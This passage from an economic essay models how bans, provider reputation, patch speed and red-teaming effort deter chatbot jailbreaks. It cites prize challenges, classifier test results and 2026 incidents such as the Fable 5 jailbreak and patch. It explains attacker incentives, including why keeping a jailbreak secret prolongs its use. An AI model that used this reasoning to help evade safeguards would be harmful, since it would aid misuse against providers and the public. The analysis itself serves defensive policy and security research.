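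Linkage doesn't necessarily require real names. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online misbehaviour usually goes unpunished because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose giving each person exactly one pseudonym, which people would collect in person at a gathering.

Friedman and Resnick describe a way to do this with cryptography, which they explain using an envelope lined with carbon paper. A person seals a letter containing a new pseudonym inside it. A trusted organisation checks who the person is and that they haven't applied before, then signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the person can prove that the pseudonym is genuine, although the organisation has never seen it. Each person would get one pseudonym per service, so a banned user couldn't return under another, and the pseudonym wouldn't reveal their name to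 the provider.

The provider would still see everything a person asked under the pseudonym, and people often tell chatbots their names, jobs and home towns. An attacker could also buy or borrow someone else's pseudonym. At present, anyone who is banned, rightly or wrongly, can open another account. A wrongly banned user with only one pseudonym could not do this, so the provider would need to handle appeals far more carefully or let its bans expire.

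## Reputation, patching and the price of a successful attempt

A ban deters people by threatening them with a loss. A provider's record might also deter them, since trying to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot seems pointless if nobody has ever managed it. Economists have studied this kind of deterrence since the 1970s, usually using the example of a chain of shops.

### The chain store

A chain has a shop in each of 100 towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open. The payoffs in each town are:

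| What happens | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The rival opens and the chain gives way | 1 | 0 |
| The rival opens and the chain starts a price war | −1 | −1 |

Once a rival has opened, a price war makes the chain worse off in that town. In the 100th and last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it gives way, and the rival, expecting this, opens. A price war in the 99th town can't protect the 100th, so the chain gives way in the 99th too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Reinhard Selten, who published the problem in 1978, called it the chain-store paradox because he thought a sensible chain would fight the early rivals anyway.

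*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolved the paradox by assuming that rivals see a small chance, say 1 in 1,000, that the chain is a tough type that always fights. An ordinary chain can then gain by imitating the tough type. In the last town, a rival stays out only if it puts the chance of toughness at 1/2 or more. In the town before, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that anyone who sees a fight will put the chance of toughness at 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight there is twice the chance of toughness, so a belief of 1/4 makes a fight likely enough, at 1/2, to keep the rival out.

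Each extra town halves the belief needed to keep rivals out, and with ten towns left it is only 1 in 1,024. Rivals who start with a belief of 1 in 1,000 therefore stay out of the first 91 towns, and the chain never has to fight there. Milgrom and Roberts independently reached a similar result in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published the same year.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989) gave a more general argument in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. A rival opens only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2. If the chain always fights, each fight therefore at least doubles the probability that rivals assign to the chain being tough. If that probability starts at 1 in 1,000, it passes 1/2 after at most nine fights, and no rival opens after that. A chain patient enough to bear nine price wars does nearly as well as one that could commit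 to fighting in advance.

### Why a chatbot's record deters less

With a chatbot, giving way means answering a forbidden request, and fighting means refusing it. The main difference is that a user loses little when an attempt fails. The rival loses as much in a price war as it could have gained, so it needs an even chance of success to make trying worthwhile. A user who would gain 100 from an answer and puts in effort worth 1 needs only a 1% chance.

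This greatly weakens Fudenberg and Levine's argument. If users keep trying until they think a refusal is at least 99% likely, each refusal may raise their belief that the policy is unbeatable by only about 1% of its current value. If that belief starts at 1 in 1,000, they could make up to 687 failed attempts before all of them gave up. If a program cut the effort per attempt to 0.01, the limit would be about 69,000. Both figures apply when everybody hears about every failure, but people have more reason to post a jailbreak that works than one that doesn't.

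A user who can test the chatbot in a few seconds also has little need to study its history, which may be out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. After that change, someone who had given up on biology questions in June had good reason to try again.

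In the chain-store game, the chain chooses whether to give way to a new competitor, but a chatbot provider usually gives way to users by mistake. The provider's reputation is therefore partly a reputation for competence, which it can't earn just by wanting to be tough.

A reputation for never answering also harms honest users, because they hear about it too. A nurse who is told that a chatbot never discusses dangerous doses will not ask, even after the provider changes its policy.

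### Why reputations fade

In the chain-store story, everyone sees exactly what the chain did. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that when others see only noisy signals of a player's actions, a player who is merely imitating a tough type will, under fairly general conditions, eventually lose a reputation for toughness, though it may last a long time.

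When every action is visible, the imitator has a strong reason not to lapse, because a single lapse exposes it. When observations are noisy, a lapse can pass for bad luck. Lapsing becomes more tempting as the imitator's reputation improves, because each lapse does less damage. But lapses leave a statistical pattern that observers will detect if they watch for long enough.

For example, a strict provider might let through 1% of forbidden requests by mistake, while a lax one that spends less on classifiers lets through 3%. Both claim to be strict. Three successes in 100 public attempts are only 3.7 times as likely with the lax provider as with the strict one, but 30 successes in 1,000 are about 500,000 times as likely.

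People could make 1,000 attempts on a popular chatbot within hours, so an undeserved reputation might fade very quickly. But Cripps and colleagues assume that the player's type never changes. A new model or classifier makes users uncertain again, so the provider, even an honest one, has to rebuild its reputation and has a new reason to protect it.

### From a success to a fix

Once a jailbreak works, other users can copy and paste it, whereas rivals who see a chain give way to a competitor learn that it is weak but still have to build their own shops. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had circulated in 131 online communities from the last weeks of 2022 through 2023. Five of them worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

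Some people sell what they find. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial tool for attacking computer systems on jailbroken Claude models. Buyers of such a tool don't need to know how to jailbreak a model.

The provider can fix a weakness once it knows about it. How many times people use a jailbreak before the fix depends on how many people have it, how easily the provider notices it and how long the fix takes. If each use has a chance δ of alerting the provider, people use the jailbreak an average of 1/δ times before the provider notices, however fast it spreads. They can keep using it until the fix is ready.

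The table compares a finder who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it once a day with a group that uses a shared one 1,000 times a day:

| Chance of detection per use | Time to fix | Uses if secret | Uses if shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 103 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 1 day | 101 | 1,100 |
| 2% | 3 days | 53 | 3,050 |

A faster fix prevents most of the use of a shared jailbreak, and better detection prevents most of the use of a secret one, but each makes almost no difference in the other case. Neither helps against someone who wanted one answer and got it on the first day. A secret jailbreak lasts more than three months on average, compared with about three days for a shared one, so a patient attacker has good reason to tell nobody.

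In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a quick fix can work. They gave several defences a single example of each jailbreaking strategy and had a language model generate similar examples for training. The best defence, a retrained input classifier, cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold and of less familiar variants more than 15-fold. This is encouraging for stopping copied techniques, but the attacks didn't adapt to the new classifier. When Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, they broke most of the defences they tested.

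### The Fable 5 patch

The best-documented patch cycle of 2026, an unusual one, began after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide a way to exploit one. In response, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls 19 days later, and that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

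The 19 days include the government's deliberations, so they don't measure how fast Anthropic can write a fix. Nobody could use Fable 5 during that time, which prevented the jailbreak along with every other use of the model.

If each retry had an independent chance of success, a persistent attacker would probably get past a 99% block rate eventually. Anthropic said that the few replies that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that the original technique had exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models. If both statements are right, the jailbreak did little additional harm, and the fix prevented little compared with the disruption it caused. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

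Reports don't always lead to a quick fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a security researcher who, with collaborators from a US computer security centre, described several ways around the Claude models' safeguards in July 2026. The researcher alleges that one still worked in December and that Anthropic hadn't answered emails about it. This is only the researcher's account, but if it is correct, that method went unpatched for more than four months.

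In the simple model, a provider with many reports should first fix the jailbreak that does the most harm per day. One used 1,000 times a day with a harm of 10 each time is as urgent as one used once a day with a harm of 10,000, but ranking by popularity alone would put the second one last.

AI companies have only recently begun to agree on a scale for how severe a jailbreak is. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic noted that there was no accepted way to describe this severity, and opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for people who find jailbreaks. Its draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has four parts, which Quartz (2026) lists as capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

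The capability part resembles the earlier definition of H as added harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak is rated severe only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere or spares them much of the skill and effort an attack would otherwise take. Getting a model to find a particular software flaw would have been a major gain before the flaw became public, but is no gain now that ordinary scanners can find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November, modelled on the scores that security teams give to ordinary software flaws.

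### Red-teaming hours as a price

Providers cannot promise that a jailbreak is impossible, but they can increase the time a skilled person needs to find one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

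If an attacker values his time at 50 an hour, the price of a successful attempt rose from about 8 to at least 350. That would deter an attacker who values the answer at 100 but not one who values it at 10,000.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype classifier system that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company invited outsiders to find one technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical.

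An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model with safeguards to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got through all eight questions, each in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

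Cunningham and colleagues tested later versions in 2026. They called a flaw high-risk if one attack answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and universal if it answered all eight in that much detail. The table compares their four systems. It gives computing costs relative to the first, and the last column covers all ordinary traffic:

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Requests refused |
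|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model. For every 10 million ordinary requests, the 2025 version would have refused about 38,000 more than an unguarded model, while the 2026 version's classifiers refuse about 5,000.

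Cost has clearly improved, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about one universal jailbreak, and would find none roughly a third of the time. They would also be expected to find 3.7 high-risk flaws, so finding only one is moderately good evidence of progress over that system. It is hardly any evidence of progress over the two-stage system, at whose rate the expected number is 1.7.

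The zero for the two-stage system also makes it look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the table therefore means that the invited participants had not succeeded by the time the test ended.

Newer models have had more testing before launch. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its own staff, the UK institute, the US government and several private organisations had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The narrower jailbreak that led to the export controls came to light within days of release. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, since a technique that unlocks a few answers about software flaws isn't universal, but it is enough for an attacker who needs only those answers.

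A technique that gets past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with and without each of two techniques that had got past earlier classifiers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one technique and to 32% with the other, where guessing would have scored about 25%. An attacker who uses the worse technique gets answers from a much less capable model, and may not be able to tell which parts are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues expect that people can find techniques that reduce accuracy less.

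### What prize hunters reveal about other attackers

The hours reported for these tests measure different things. The UK institute's 7 hours is how long its experts took to succeed, whereas Anthropic's 3,700 hours is the combined time of 339 people, nearly all of whom failed. The winner of the universal prize can't have spent more than the seven days the challenge lasted. In the later tests, participants took an average of 27 hours, by their own estimates, to find each of the four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system.

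If finding a jailbreak were pure luck, every attacker would need about 3,700 hours on average, or nearly two years of full-time work. If it is mostly skill, a few people could perhaps do it in a week and the rest could not do it at all. The tests suggest that skill matters a lot, but they can't separate its effect from that of luck.

Prize hunters also don't work at ordinary rates. The $55,000 comes to about $15 per hour spent by the 339 participants, and Anthropic had promised only $30,000 of it in advance, in an offer made two days after the challenge began. In the earlier programme, a single maximum prize would have been at most $5 an hour. Most of these people must have been working partly for interest or recognition, as Inie and colleagues' interviewees were. Their hours are therefore weak evidence of when someone with a serious criminal purpose would give up.

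Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't investigate people who kept setting them off, and participants had no reason to fear a ban.

Other conditions made the task harder than a real attack may be. A universal jailbreak had to work on every question, but an attacker may need an answer to only one. A criminal group with money could also hire someone who had already shown the necessary skill.

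A successful attempt also takes less effort once people share what they find. If a jailbreak took 30 hours to find and people use it 3,100 times before the fix, as in the earlier table, that is only about 35 seconds of searching per use, and the people who copy it do no searching at all. To judge its safety, a provider therefore needs to know how much searching all users do in total, rather than how much the average user would be willing to do.

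Suppose 1,000 hobbyists each spend an hour a week looking for a universal jailbreak and share what they find, and one turns up for every 3,700 hours of searching, as in the public challenge. They would find one about every 26 days. If they stop searching while they have one that works, the share of time during which a working jailbreak is available is:

| Time to fix | One success per 3,700 hours | One success per 7,400 hours |
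|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10% | 5% |
| 19 days | 42% | 27% |
| 120 days | 82% | 70% |

If T is the time to fix a jailbreak and S is the average time to find the next one, users have a working jailbreak for a fraction T/(T + S) of the time. Halving the time to fix jailbreaks therefore reduces this fraction as much as doubling the time needed to find them. Even a very robust classifier gives poor protection if the provider leaves each report unread for four months.

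The searching time may not stay at 1,000 hours a week. Attackers can use AI models to automate the search. Providers can automate their own red-teaming too, and can put more computing into it than most attackers. Whether a successful attempt becomes harder or easier over time depends on which side gains more from automation, and these tests don't measure that.

### Holding back a release

A provider can delay a model's release if it thinks a successful attempt at misuse still takes too little effort. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them. He wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026) quotes his explanation in *Anthropic announces six-week delay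 for latest frontier model to address security* that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

The pause in releases concerns what users could get out of models that Anthropic has already trained. It is separate from the six-week delay in the headline of *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), which the article describes as a postponement of the next model's pretraining, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

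Delaying a model's release is like refusing every request to it, so the earlier threshold rule applies, with weeks in place of requests. Suppose a new model would bring honest users 50,000 a week in benefits beyond what the older models provide, and that misuse with the present classifiers would do 80,000 a week in extra harm. Better classifiers will be ready in ten weeks. Releasing the model now would produce a net loss of 300,000 over that time, so the provider should wait. If the extra harm were only 40,000 a week, waiting would forgo a net benefit of 100,000.

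As with a single answer, both numbers are smaller if a competitor offers an equally capable model. The provider itself may then lose more by waiting, because its customers could leave permanently.

The calculation also leaves out the fact that a provider can end a delay at any time but can't take back an answer. This favours waiting a little longer than the averages suggest when the estimate of harm is very uncertain and more testing would reduce that uncertainty. Meanwhile, the provider can offer the model to vetted customers, who then lose nothing from the pause in general release.

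A pause could also help a provider's reputation more than any statement about its safeguards, because the provider gives up revenue that one indifferent to misuse would want to keep. That makes the pause a costly signal, like the degree in Spence's model. The cost of Anthropic's pause is hard to estimate. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors were also reacting to the training delay and other news that day. But if investors do reward pauses, a provider that cares little about misuse could profit from one too, and outsiders would learn less from it.
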